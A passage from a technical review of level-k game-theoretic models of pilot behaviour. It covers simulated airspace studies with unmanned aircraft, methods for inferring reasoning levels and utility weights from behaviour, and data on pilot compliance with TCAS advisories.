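Here π(a|m) is the probability of action a when the pilot observes m, π¹ always picks the action with the highest value, and ε is a small number. Training stops when the average reward levels off. This method guarantees only a local maximum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve. A "level-1 pilot" therefore responds well to level 0, but not necessarily in the best possible way.

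Albaba and Yildiz add that a modeller can train a pilot against all the lower levels together, which would give a version of the cognitive hierarchy.

### Three simulated airspaces

Yildiz and colleagues applied the method to increasingly complex traffic. In *Predicting Pilot Behavior in Medium Scale Scenarios*, Yildiz, Agogino and Brat simulated 50 aircraft on a grid. In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airspace Integration* (2017), Musavi, Onural and colleagues simulated 180 piloted aircraft and one unmanned aircraft system (UAS). *A 3D Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* added altitude, eight more pilots and two more UAS.

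| | 50 aircraft | 180 aircraft, one UAS | 188 aircraft, three UAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace | 80 by 80 grid, one altitude | 600 by 300 km, one altitude | 600 by 300 km, up to 45,000 feet |
| What the pilot observes of the traffic | whether another aircraft is about to reach each of eight points ahead | whether an aircraft is heading for each of six nearby zones, and from which of four ranges of angle | whether there is an intruder, its direction, and the type of encounter |
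| What else the pilot knows | own orientation, last action, best move for the path and for the destination | last action, best move for the path and for the destination | last action, direction relative to the path |
| Possible observations | 2⁹ × 3³ = 13,824 | 5⁶ × 3³ = 421,875 | a neural network replaces the table |
| Actions | straight, diagonally left or right | straight, 45 degrees left or right | the same, or pitch 10 degrees up or down |
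| What lowers the reward | sharing a grid point, having neighbours, leaving the path, changing heading | aircraft within 500 feet, aircraft within 5 nautical miles, closing on an intruder, leaving the path, manoeuvring | aircraft within NMAC distance, aircraft within 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet, closing on an intruder, pointing away from the path |
| What raises it | nearing the destination | nearing the destination | nothing |
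| Time between decisions | one grid step | about 20 seconds | 5 seconds |

In all three simulations, level-0 pilots fly straight ahead. None of the simulations includes TCAS, although Musavi and colleagues say that a modeller could add its advisories. Unlike the encounter models described so far, these simulations measure safety by counting separation violations. On the grid, a violation means that two aircraft share a point. In the later studies, it means that they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and, in three dimensions, also within 1,000 feet vertically. The horizontal threshold is about 60 times that of an NMAC, so most violations are nowhere near a collision.

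### Fifty aircraft on a grid

Yildiz and colleagues imagine a future airspace in which pilots keep their aircraft apart using ADS-B, a system through which aircraft broadcast their position and velocity to each other. In their scenario, 50 aircraft head for the same central sector.

In the first two scenarios, the aircraft start in patterns that produce no violations if everyone flies straight. Yildiz and colleagues replaced level-0 pilots with level-1 pilots, a few at a time, until all 50 were at level 1. Violations rose as more pilots were replaced, and rose more in the pattern with less free space. The researchers suggest that letting pilots navigate tightly spaced traffic without ground control carries serious risks.

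Part of that risk comes from how the model trains its pilots. Each level-1 pilot expects the others to fly straight. This is correct for a single level-1 pilot among 49 level-0 pilots, but when all 50 are at level 1, it is wrong whenever another pilot turns. The pilots also have a reason to turn even when there is no conflict, because the reward function penalises aircraft at neighbouring grid points.

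In the third scenario, Yildiz and colleagues reduced the number of points each pilot could observe from eight to three, to represent either a poorer display or a pilot unable to use more information. If the other inputs stay the same, this leaves only 432 possible observations. Violations increased, and the harm grew more than proportionally with the number of self-navigating aircraft. A planner could test another display by changing these observations and retraining the pilots.

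For the last scenario, Yildiz and colleagues placed between 10 and 80 aircraft at random and used the same 10/60/30 mix of levels as in the earlier examples, citing laboratory experiments. The average distance from the assigned path rose in proportion to the number of aircraft, but violations rose almost with the square of that number. The number of pairs of aircraft that could meet grows in the same way, roughly quadrupling from 780 to 3,160 when the number of aircraft doubles from 40 to 80. Pilots who didn't reason about each other might well produce the same curve, so it is little evidence for the level-k part of the model.

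### One unmanned aircraft among 180 piloted ones

Musavi and colleagues replaced the grid with continuous movement. They took starting positions, speeds and headings from a flight-tracking website's data for Colorado on 11 March 2015, then moved aircraft from several altitudes to a single one to imitate the denser traffic they expected in future. The aircraft turn gradually, completing about 63% of a heading change in the first 10 seconds.

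The UAS flies between fixed waypoints at 340 knots. Its sense-and-avoid algorithm projects the paths of the UAS and the other aircraft forward, and changes the UAS's velocity if the two would come too close. Musavi and colleagues tested two published algorithms, which they call SAA1 and SAA2. SAA1 generally makes larger detours than SAA2.

Musavi and colleagues began with single encounters between the UAS, running SAA1, and one piloted aircraft, approaching each other at 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees. The UAS and the pilot both detected the conflict 20 seconds before they would lose separation, and both could manoeuvre. They tested each angle with a level-1 pilot and with a level-2 pilot.

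| Angle | Pilot who kept more separation | Pilot who strayed further from course |
|---|---|---|
| 45 degrees | level 1 | level 1 |
| 90 degrees | level 2, slightly | level 1 |
| 135 degrees | level 1 | level 1 |
| 180 degrees | level 1 | level 1 |

The level-1 pilot learned to fly among aircraft that never turn, so it makes the whole manoeuvre alone. The level-2 pilot leaves part of the manoeuvre to the other aircraft because it learned among level-1 pilots, who do turn. The UAS also turns, so the level-2 pilot's expectation is more accurate and part of the level-1 pilot's detour is unnecessary. The detour still usually increased separation. A sense-and-avoid algorithm would therefore look safer in a test against level-1 pilots than in the same test against level-2 pilots.

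Musavi and colleagues don't explain the exception at 90 degrees. The pilot's coarse observations may have contributed, because 90 degrees is the border between two of the four ranges of angle that the pilot can tell apart. But 180 degrees is also a border, and the usual pattern held there. One small reversal among only four angles doesn't support a strong conclusion. Musavi and colleagues found the same general pattern with SAA2.

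In the crowded airspace, Musavi and colleagues used the same 10/60/30 mix, while noting that it may not represent pilots. They first varied how much pilots cared about safety, which they measured as the sum of the three safety weights (collision, separation and closing on an intruder) divided by the sum of the other three (destination, path and effort). As this ratio increased, all aircraft strayed further from their paths. Violations fell at first but rose beyond a certain point, because pilots who swerved widely around one aircraft disturbed the rest of the traffic. When they repeated the test with only two aircraft, in 5,000 encounters run 1,000 times for each ratio, violations kept falling as the ratio increased.

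Planners who tested only two aircraft would therefore have chosen as much caution as possible, which was wrong for busy airspace. Crowding may cause the turning point, since a large detour is more likely to meet another aircraft. The training may also cause it, since most of the pilots are at level 1 and expect nobody else to turn. A modeller could test this by training pilots among the full mix of levels and seeing whether the turning point remains.

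When Musavi and colleagues increased SAA1's distance and time horizons, the UAS made larger detours, the pilots made smaller ones, and violations generally fell. Beyond some point, the extra caution stopped improving safety because the UAS was disturbing traffic unnecessarily. SAA2 became steadily safer as its distance horizon increased, but SAA1 still had fewer violations overall. Adding more UAS increased violations, detours and flight times.

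### Adding altitude

With a third dimension, the table of values no longer fits in an ordinary computer's memory. Albaba and Yildiz calculate that a table for 421,875 possible combinations of observations takes 54 megabytes, and that adding six observed variables with five possible values each would increase it to about 800 gigabytes. *A 3D Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* therefore uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. A network can also generalise, giving similar values to similar situations even if it was not trained on all of them.

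The simulated pilots still had a coarse view. The network's inputs include whether the intruder is to the left or right and whether it is above or below, but not how far away it is. The inputs allow at most 20,250 different observations, fewer than the earlier table held. According to the study, exact angles could replace the left-or-right and above-or-below inputs.

The violation rate depended heavily on how far away pilots first noticed other aircraft. In 5,000 random encounters between two piloted aircraft, the pilots could look 20 seconds ahead and decide every 5 seconds. When one pilot was exactly one level above the other, and so was right about the other's level, 96.6% of encounters ended in a violation if pilots noticed traffic only within 5 nautical miles. This is expected, because 5 nautical miles is also the separation they were supposed to maintain. Extending the range to 10 nautical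 miles reduced violations to 11.9% of encounters, including 9.8% that no manoeuvre could have resolved.

When both pilots were at the same level, 41.2% of encounters ended in a violation even with the 10-mile range. Musavi (2017), in *A Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a master's thesis that reports the same simulations, follows one such encounter closely. Two aircraft fly towards each other 1,000 feet apart in altitude. The closest distances during the encounter were:

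| Pilots | Horizontal distance, nautical miles | Vertical distance, feet |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and level 0 | 2.7 | 1,825 |
| Level 2 and level 1 | 4.5 | 1,471 |
| Level 1 and level 1 | 0.5 | 991 |
| Level 1, switching to level 2, and level 1 | 3.5 | 1,051 |
| Both fly straight on | 0.54 | 1,000 |

The two level-1 pilots turned towards each other because each expected the other to continue straight. They would have kept separation if neither had done anything. They lost it by only 9 feet of altitude, but even an event this small can count as a violation.

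### Letting pilots change level

The fourth row of the table uses dynamic level-k reasoning, a term from the three-dimensional study. A pilot in conflict first acts at their current level. If the conflict persists, the pilot switches level with probability one half, from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. If the conflict ends, the pilot stays at the same level. Level-0 pilots never switch.

Suppose two level-1 pilots both apply this rule. Each decision has four equally likely results: neither pilot switches, only the first does, only the second does, or both do. If neither or both switch, the pilots are still at the same level as each other. Half the time exactly one switches, which leaves one pilot at level 1 and the other at level 2, as level-k reasoning requires. The chance that they are still at the same level after n decisions is (1/2)ⁿ, and they take two decisions on average to reach different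 levels.

No other probability works faster. If each pilot switches with probability p, exactly one does so with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. The time this takes depends on how often the pilots decide:

| Time between decisions | Expected wait | Pairs still mismatched after 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 6% |
| 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 50% |

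With 5 seconds between decisions, most pairs resolve their conflict within the 20 seconds that these simulated pilots can look ahead. With the 20-second interval from the 2017 study, the expected time to resolve it is twice as long as that 20-second warning. TCAS advisories give a similarly short warning, so pilots who reconsidered that slowly would often have no time for a second decision. After one pilot switches, the aircraft also needs time to undo the first turn.

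Deciding more often creates a different problem. Five seconds after a pilot commands a turn, the simulated aircraft has completed only about 39% of it, so a manoeuvre that will succeed may not yet appear to be working. If a level-1 pilot and a level-2 pilot both see a conflict at that moment, the rule gives them an even chance of ending up at the same level. Under the same rule, a level-1 pilot who has met a level-0 pilot, and was right to expect the other aircraft to fly straight on, may also switch to level 2 and start relying on that aircraft to move.

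These mistakes are possible because the pilot switches without considering what the other aircraft did. Albaba and Yildiz suggest a more realistic method, in which the pilot updates a belief about the other aircraft's policy during the encounter and then computes a new best response, but they consider it computationally demanding. The coin toss is also a simplification and isn't based on data from pilots.

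The published results used a more favourable rule than the coin toss. According to Musavi, the simulations chose one of the two pilots at random and switched only that one. Because exactly one pilot switched every time, the expected wait fell from two decisions to one. But this rule requires coordination that two crews acting separately wouldn't have.

With this version and the 10-mile range, violations in encounters that the pilots could have resolved fell from 11.1% to 2.6%. This is a large reduction, but not the one a user should expect from two independent coin tosses. The 11.1% is also hard to reconcile with the 41.2% for pilots at the same level. If both figures describe the same encounters, about 30% must have been impossible to resolve, compared with 9.8% when the pilots were one level apart. The pilots' levels should not affect whether any manoeuvre could resolve an encounter.

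### Who should give way

The 2017 study and the three-dimensional study compared making the pilots, the UAS or both responsible for avoiding a conflict. In the 2017 study, Musavi and colleagues found the fewest violations when only the UAS gave way, whereas the three-dimensional study found the fewest when the pilots and the UAS both did. Each result held for both sense-and-avoid algorithms.

The way the algorithms predict motion explains the 2017 result. They project the other aircraft's path forward, which gave correct predictions when the UAS alone was responsible, because the simulation then made every pilot hold course. In level-k terms, the UAS behaved like a level-1 player among level-0 players. When the pilots could also manoeuvre, it often met other level-1 players. Musavi and colleagues likewise found that pilots strayed further from course when they shared responsibility than when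 they bore it alone, and attributed this to the pilots' wrong assumptions about the UAS.

But if every pilot holds course by order, the option that came out safest assumes perfect compliance with a rule instead of modelling pilots' decisions. These researchers criticise other simulations for the same assumption. To recommend such a rule, a planner would need to know how often pilots would break it when they saw an unmanned aircraft approaching.

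In the three-dimensional study, pilots could also climb or descend, and could switch reasoning level. Switching should make shared responsibility safer, because it corrects some of the mismatches that caused trouble before. Pilots strayed further from course when they alone were responsible, again the reverse of the 2017 result.

The two studies may also have counted different things. Musavi and colleagues counted only violations between the UAS and piloted aircraft. According to its text, the three-dimensional study counted violations among all aircraft, but the title of the chart showing the result mentions only those between piloted aircraft and UAS. This difference could decide the outcome, because there are 564 possible pairs of one UAS and one piloted aircraft but 17,578 pairs of piloted aircraft. If violations between piloted aircraft count, an option that forbids all pilots to turn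 will look dangerous however well the UAS behave, because it leaves the pilots' conflicts with one another unresolved. Neither result is a sound basis for a rule until someone runs both options in the same airspace and counts violations the same way.

### How the training can mislead

A policy can earn a high average reward in training and still be a poor model of a pilot. Suppose a level-2 pilot trains among level-1 pilots who always turn away promptly. It rarely meets an aircraft that keeps coming, so it gets little practice at dealing with one. If it later meets a level-0 pilot or another level-2 pilot, its behaviour in the most dangerous part of the encounter may still be almost as random as it was when training began.

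This can easily be mistaken for human error. In highway simulations that used the same learning method, Albaba and Yildiz found that average reward levelled off fairly quickly while the policy's randomness kept falling very slowly, which they attribute to some situations coming up too rarely for the program to learn much about them. A modeller should therefore record how often each situation came up in training, and treat the policy's choices in rare ones as unlearned. Running each policy against every level, including its own, reveals the narrow training more directly. The gap between violation rates of 11.9% and 41.2% is one such result.

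Coarse observations cause a different error, because the policy must choose the same probabilities for situations that call for different actions. In the 2017 study, a pilot could not distinguish an aircraft 1.1 nautical miles away from one 4.9 miles away if both were in the same direction and approaching at a similar angle. The value that the program learns for such an observation is an average over the real situations behind it:

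Q(m, a) = [sum of P(s|m) × Q(s, a) over all situations s that look like m]

P(s|m) is the probability that the real situation is s when the pilot observes m, and it depends on the traffic during training. In sparse traffic, an aircraft in the outer zone may usually be harmless, so the trainee learns to ignore it. In dense traffic, the same observation may require a turn. A policy can therefore fail in a new airspace even though the pilot's goals and level haven't changed. If violations change a lot when the modeller makes the zones finer or extends the pilot's range, as they did between 5 and 10 miles, that is a sign of this problem. Some coarseness is realistic, because people can't process everything on a display, but the modeller should base the amount on what pilots notice, not on the size of a table.

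The reward weights can produce unsafe behaviour even when training works perfectly. Suppose all six weights in the 2017 study were equal (an invented setting). A pilot who turns 45 degrees away from the path for one 20-second step loses 1 unit of reward for effort and 1 for progress and course-keeping combined, ignoring the time the turn takes. The pilot also loses 2 units for each step in which an intruder is within 5 nautical miles and getting closer. Turning to avoid a single step of lost separation would therefore gain the pilot nothing, and the pilot might learn to accept the lost separation.

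The average reward won't show this, because good course-keeping can make up for lost separation. Modellers need to vary the weights and count violations and detours separately, both in traffic and in single encounters. If violations stay high while pilots keep closely to their paths, the safety weights are probably too low. If violations and detours rise together, pilots may be overreacting. Either pattern shows how the simulated pilots behave, but not which weights real pilots have. None of the three studies estimated its weights from pilots' choices.

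## Estimating goals and reasoning levels from behaviour

To estimate utility weights and reasoning levels instead of setting them by hand, a modeller has to infer from pilots' behaviour what they wanted and what they expected of each other. This is difficult mainly because one manoeuvre usually fits several combinations of weights and level, and these can predict very different behaviour in the next encounter.

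### One climb, several explanations

In an earlier example, two aircraft flew level on an exact collision course with 15 seconds to go, and TCAS told one pilot to climb and the other to descend, both at 25 feet per second. Suppose the weights are still 2 for staying on course and 1 for obeying the advisory, but the modeller doesn't know the collision weight. The pilot told to climb chooses the lowest climb rate that makes the difference between the two aircraft's vertical speeds, in feet per second, at least equal to the collision weight, but never climbs faster than advised. Suppose also that level-0 pilots follow advisories exactly and that each pilot assumes the other has the same weights.

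The modeller sees the first pilot climb at 10 feet per second. This could be a level-1 pilot with a collision weight of 35, who expects the other aircraft to descend at 25 feet per second and supplies the remaining 10. It could equally be a level-2 pilot with a collision weight of 10, who expects the other pilot, at level 1, to hold altitude and leave the manoeuvre to the climbing aircraft, and so supplies all 10.

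The two explanations make these predictions, in feet per second:

| Observation | Level 1, collision weight 35 | Level 2, collision weight 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Climb in the original encounter | 10 | 10 |
| Climb if the aircraft starts 75 feet above the other | 5 | 5 |
| Climb if the pilot knows the other aircraft will hold its course | 25 | 10 |
| Climb if both advisories are for 42 feet per second | 0 | 10 |
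| Descent the pilot expects from the other aircraft, if asked | 25 | 0 |

As the second row shows, a modeller could record thousands of encounters with different starting heights and still be unable to choose between the explanations. The third row is the most useful, because it fixes what the pilot expects and leaves only the weight to estimate. It also shows that the difference matters, because if the other aircraft were unmanned and held its course, the first pilot would clear it by 375 feet and the second by only 150, ignoring the time needed to accelerate.

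Asking pilots what they expect separates the explanations directly. Gill and Rosokha add that stated beliefs can reveal people who don't fit level-k at all, for example because they are confused or copying someone else. But asking what pilots expect isn't always enough. If level-0 pilots fly straight on, a level-1 pilot with a collision weight of 10 matches the last column in every row. To distinguish this pilot from the level-2 pilot, the modeller would have to ask why the pilot expects the other aircraft to stay level.

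A modeller can also estimate only the ratios between weights from choices, because doubling every weight leaves every best response unchanged. When choices are noisy, lambda depends on the units of utility, so the modeller has to fix either lambda or one weight before estimating the rest.

Levels can be hard to identify even when the modeller knows the weights. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) states formally that a choice reveals a player's level only if every level in the range leads to a different action. In its counterexample, two players each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. If a level-0 player claims some of the items, a level-1 player claims the rest, and a level-2 player claims the same items as level 0. When the number of actions is limited, actions must eventually repeat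 as the level rises, so a single choice between climbing, descending and holding course can distinguish at most three levels.

### Estimating both at once from real drivers

Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, estimated levels and weights together from recordings of real traffic. In each recording, one driver had to merge into a lane that another was using. The recordings show both drivers' actions every half second, so each gives many more choices than a one-decision encounter does. The method has four steps:

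1. Guess how much drivers care about progress, comfort and safety.
2. Work out what a driver with those weights would do at each level, allowing for noisy choice.
3. Calculate from the recorded actions how probable each level is for each driver.
4. Adjust the weights to make the recorded actions more probable, and repeat from step 2.

Different assumptions about reasoning produced different weights from the same 30 interactions. When the program inferred the levels, the merging driver appeared to balance all three goals, while the driver with right of way appeared to care mostly about progress and comfort. When it assumed that both drivers reasoned one step ahead, they both appeared to care mostly about safety and comfort. When a third version assigned one driver to lead and the other to follow, the estimates for the driver with right of way fell into two separate groups, depending on the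 initial guess.

The version that inferred levels also predicted best. In 15 further interactions, it matched the drivers' decisions on whether to yield 93% of the time, against 73% for the one-step version and 60% for the leader-follower version. The percentages are rough because there were so few interactions, but they are evidence for inferring levels rather than assuming them. They can't confirm that the weights are right, because nobody knows the drivers' true weights. The method also assumes that each driver stays at one level throughout an interaction, and Tian and colleagues noticed signs in the recordings that drivers may change levels.

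### Fitting weights to simulated pilots

The closest attempt in aviation is *Predicting the behavior of interacting humans by fusing data from multiple sources* (Schlicht, Lee and colleagues, 2012). The researchers wanted to know whether a modeller could combine a few expensive trials in a realistic simulator with many cheap ones, such as online experiments with less experienced people. They used simulated pilots instead of people in all the trials, chose the pilots' utility weights themselves, and tested how well several methods could predict the pilots' choices.

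Two pilots are on a near-collision course, and each chooses one change of heading, which both then hold for 5 seconds. Each pilot's utility is

u = w × (distance between the aircraft at the end) − (1 − w) × (size of the heading change)

so a single weight, w, sets how much the pilot cares about separation compared with staying on course. At w = 0.80 the simulated pilots barely turn, and at 0.98 they turn sharply. Every pilot is at level 1 and believes the other will pick a heading change at random, up to 1 radian (57 degrees) either way. The pilots choose by Lee and Wolpert's relaxed strategies, comparing a few sampled turns against a few sampled positions of the other aircraft.

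Fixing the level at 1 removes the identification problem. Schlicht and colleagues justify this choice by noting that people tend to reason only a few steps and that higher levels hardly changed the predicted choices in this scenario. Fixing the level at 1 also makes each pilot's weight easier to estimate, because a level-1 pilot expects the other pilot to turn at random and so has no reason to consider what the other pilot wants.

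The realistic and cheap versions differed in one respect: pilots in the cheap version had no instrument panel and had to judge the other aircraft's position and speed by eye. Schlicht and colleagues compared three approaches:

| Method | How it predicts the pilots' turns | How it uses the cheap trials |
|---|---|---|
| Locally weighted | averages the turns from earlier encounters, counting the most similar ones most | predicts from the cheap trials first, then uses that prediction as an extra input |
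| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | finds the most probable pair of weights, then simulates pilots who have them | pools all the trials, as if both groups of pilots had the same weights |
| Bayesian | simulates every candidate pair of weights, then averages the results by how probable each pair is | assumes that the two groups' weights are similar but not necessarily equal |

The locally weighted method needs no theory of how pilots decide. The other two methods, which are model-based, assume that the level-1 model is right and estimate only its weights. Schlicht and colleagues also ran the locally weighted and MAP methods on the realistic trials alone, to see what the less realistic trials added.

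In the training encounters, the other aircraft approached from straight ahead or from 45 degrees to either side. In the test encounters, it approached from 22.5 degrees to either side, so every method had to predict turns in situations it had not seen. Each method's score was the prediction error of a model with the true weights, divided by the method's error. A score of 1 means the method predicted about as well as if it had known the weights.

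In the realistic version, the two pilots' true weights were 0.89 and 0.90. In the cheap version, they were the same, slightly lower (0.88 and 0.89) or much lower (0.80 and 0.81). The lower weights represented novices who behave differently from experts. Model-based methods predicted better overall than locally weighted ones. Adding 1,000 cheap trials improved the model-based predictions when the novices' and experts' weights were equal or nearly equal. Cheap trials also improved the locally weighted predictions, except when there were only 100 of them.

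The conditions favoured the model-based methods, which used the same decision model that had produced the data, so their assumptions about how the pilots reasoned were correct. The Bayesian method also started from a prior centred on the true weights, which a modeller working with real pilots would not know. The study shows that the weights can be estimated if pilots decide this way, but gives no evidence that real pilots do.

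### No fit to real pilots

The same approach has since been used with real drivers. Schlicht and Morris (2017), in *Estimating the risk associated with transportation technology using multifidelity simulation*, combined data from a driving simulator with speeds that Minnesota's transport department had measured on real roads. They first checked that people drove at similar speeds in both settings when only ordinary road signs were present. They then used the simulator to study signs displayed inside the car. When these replaced the roadside signs, typical speeds rose from 106% to 124% of the limit. Schlicht and Morris predicted speeds with a simple regression and did not estimate levels or utility weights. A modeller of pilots could likewise compare simulated and real behaviour under current conditions before using the simulator to test a new design.

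No published study appears to estimate levels or utility weights from real pilots, or from people flying a simulator. Albaba and Yildiz wrote in 2019 that there was little data, if any, on encounters with unmanned aircraft to test their model against. Recordings of ordinary flights exist, but researchers have used them for other purposes. The neural network in *ASCENT* (2026), for example, predicts the paths of small aircraft near airports without control towers directly from their earlier movements and surroundings.

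A modeller can't measure pilots' levels in a laboratory game and assume that they hold in aircraft encounters. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* found no correlation between people's estimated levels in two families of games, and someone who ranked above another person in one family did not reliably do so in the other. The numerical example suggests that it would be better to estimate the weights first, by having pilots in a simulator meet aircraft that they know will hold course. The pilots could then meet other crews and say what they expect those crews to do, which would help to identify the levels.

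### Updating a belief about someone's level

Once a modeller has a policy for each level, every action a person takes is evidence about which level that person is at. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of level k:

new P(k) = P(k) × π_k(a|m) / [sum of P(j) × π_j(a|m) over all levels j]

P(k) is the probability of level k before the action, and π_k(a|m) is the probability that a level-k player who observes m takes action a. The driving study used this rule in its third step. Li, Li and colleagues (2019) applied the rule in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* to a simulated self-driving car deciding how to deal with a simulated human driver. The car starts with a probability of 0.5 that the driver is level 1 and 0.5 that the driver is level 2.

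Suppose an unmanned aircraft starts with the same belief about an approaching pilot. Level-1 pilots usually turn away early, while level-2 pilots tend to wait for the other aircraft to move. The pilot holds course for 5 seconds, and then for another 5. With invented probabilities, the calculation is:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of holding course in the first 5 seconds | 0.20 | 0.70 |
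| Belief × chance | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Belief after 5 seconds (each product divided by 0.45) | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Chance of holding course in the next 5 seconds | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Belief × chance | 0.022 | 0.311 |
| Belief after 10 seconds (each product divided by 0.333) | 0.07 | 0.93 |

If the pilot had turned in the second interval instead, the probability of level 2 would have fallen only from 0.78 to 0.70, because in this example a level-2 pilot also turns 60% of the time at that point.

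The result depends on which explanations the modeller includes. Suppose some level-1 pilots care little about separation and hold course exactly as often as level-2 pilots do. If the three types start out equally probable, the same two observations reduce the probability of a careful level-1 pilot to 3% and raise the other two to 48% each. More observations of this kind could not distinguish those two. If the modeller left out the careless type, the calculated probability of level 2 would be 93%, even if the pilot was a careless level-1.

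The rule also requires the model to treat choices as noisy. If the model assigns zero probability to a level-1 pilot holding course, one moment of hesitation reduces the probability of level 1 to zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

Like the modeller, the people in the model may be inferring each other's levels. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) uses a model of this kind, which earlier work had fitted to human participants. Players at level 2 or above update a belief about their opponent's level during the game, and one of the model's five parameters sets how strongly they react to the evidence.

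### Inferring people's levels in a penny-matching game

Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*, tested Bayesian inference of levels on real people. In their version of the game, a computer hides treasure on the left or the right, and a person wins the round by choosing to dig on the same side. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, so the computer can win more than half the time only if people's choices follow a pattern it can predict.

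The level-0 person expects the computer to hide the treasure on the same side as last time, and digs there. The levels above follow by best response, and after four of them the choices repeat. Their rules can be restated in terms of what the person does after each result:

| Level | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | repeats the last choice | switches |
| 1 | switches | switches |
| 2 | switches | repeats the last choice |
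| 3 | repeats the last choice | repeats the last choice |

After a win, a person's next choice can't distinguish level 0 from level 3, or level 1 from level 2. After a loss, it can't distinguish level 0 from level 1, or level 2 from level 3. The program therefore needs data from both wins and losses to identify a level. It also accounts for people changing level between rounds, and estimates during play how likely each person is to do so. It assumes that people follow their current level's rule about 95% of the time.

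Thirty volunteers each played two games of 150 rounds, in random order. In one game the computer used this method, and in the other it chose at random. The volunteers did not know that the computer had two strategies. The level-inferring program finished ahead of 27 of the 30, while the random one was about even on average. Tian and colleagues also ran the level-inferring program against simulated players who followed the model exactly. It gained points only slightly faster against them than against people, which Tian and colleagues take as indirect evidence that the model captures something important about human choices.

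The result is good evidence that people's choices were predictable, but weaker evidence that they reasoned in levels. All four levels are also simple habits of repeating or switching, which a person could follow without thinking about the computer. The experiment compared the program only with random play, so we can't tell from it whether a program that learned such habits directly would have done as well. Hagelbarger built such a program in the 1950s, and it won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53%. The 2019 program may not have needed a much higher rate, since winning about 55% of rounds would have been enough to beat 90% of the volunteers if they had all been equally predictable.

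### Assigned levels and observed behaviour

Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, assigned levels in advance rather than estimating them from each person's choices, as the program in the penny-matching study did. They recruited 83 software and IT workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, to defend a simulated six-node computer network, and analysed the results of the 80 who finished. In each of 40 rounds, the person chose one node to protect while an attacking program chose one to attack. The attacker learned from its own rewards but had no model of the defender, so the researchers treated it as level 0. They treated the human defenders as level 1 because they assumed a person is more sophisticated than a bot, but they state that they do not claim people played at that level.

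Half of the participants saw only the payoffs and the result of each round. The other half also saw forecasts, calculated from the attacker's policy and shown on the network diagram. These forecasts contain the information a level-1 defender would need to choose a best response. On average, participants with forecasts protected 85.9% of the data and those without protected 85.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). Participants also chose which version to play, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

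The protection score is weak evidence of how people reasoned. Someone who defends a random node against a random attacker fails to stop five attacks in six, and each successful attack takes a sixth of the data on average. That defender would protect 31/36 of the data, or 86.1%, without any reasoning. The real attacker was harder to defend against, because it chose at random in about two thirds of the first ten rounds but in only 8% of the last ten. Even so, a score of about 86% is not evidence of level-1 play.

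The clearest finding was that people were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose the same node again after a successful defence than after a failure. With forecasts, for example, they chose it again 36% of the time after a success and 13% after a failure, compared with 17% for a random choice among six nodes. The automated defenders showed no such pattern. Aref and colleagues consider the human pattern consistent with prospect theory, in which losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, but note that a habit of repeating what worked and changing what didn't would also produce it.

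In the penny-matching model, that habit defines level 0, but the cyber-defence study labelled its participants level 1. To test that label, a researcher would have to calculate the best response to the attacker's policy in every round and check whether it predicted people's choices better than the habit did. Aref and colleagues logged an estimate of the attacker's policy in each round, so their data may allow this test.

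## Checking the model against what people do

A level-k model can fit the data used to build it and still fail to predict what pilots do next. A user deciding whether to rely on one can ask for four kinds of evidence, from the weakest to the strongest:

| Test | What the modeller has to show | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | The logic makes sense, and the results change in sensible directions | Many different models behave sensibly |
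| Matching known flight paths | Simulated aircraft fly much as other data say they do | The modeller may have picked the levels or weights that gave a match |
| Predicting new behaviour | The model predicts encounters it has never met, with every setting fixed in advance | A simpler model might predict them equally well |
| Beating a simpler model | It predicts the same new encounters better than a model whose pilots ignore each other's decisions | The advantage might disappear under a new design |

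Musavi and colleagues call the first test face validation and consider the third, predictive validation, the most definitive. They say that to pass it, a model should match both averages, such as the number of separation violations, and individual encounters, including how close the aircraft came and what the pilots did. The fourth test is needed because a level-k model could predict well even if pilots did not reason about each other.

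### How often pilots follow advisories

When TCAS issues an advisory, the aircraft's transponder can report it to a radar on the ground, so researchers can compare the advice with what the aircraft then did. Kuchar and Drumm describe such monitoring around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006. In roughly 200,000 flight hours, the radar recorded 1,725 advisories, about nine a day.

For climb advisories, only 13% of pilots responded as TCAS assumes, by starting to climb within 5 seconds and reaching 1,500 feet per minute. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction. Lee and Wolpert give the last two figures as 64% and 23%, and present all three as if they covered every kind of advisory.

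More recent European data show how much such figures depend on the definition of compliance. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, examined a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. The recordings covered over nine million flight hours and included 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds.

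They scored each response in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory with the speed TCAS advised. Method B also considers what the aircraft was doing before the advisory, and allows the pilot 5 seconds to react and a normal rate of acceleration. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS advises a climb, and 8 seconds later it is descending at only 600. Method A counts this as a response in the opposite direction because the aircraft is still descending. Method B counts the pilot as following the advisory because a pilot responding normally could not have done much more in that time.

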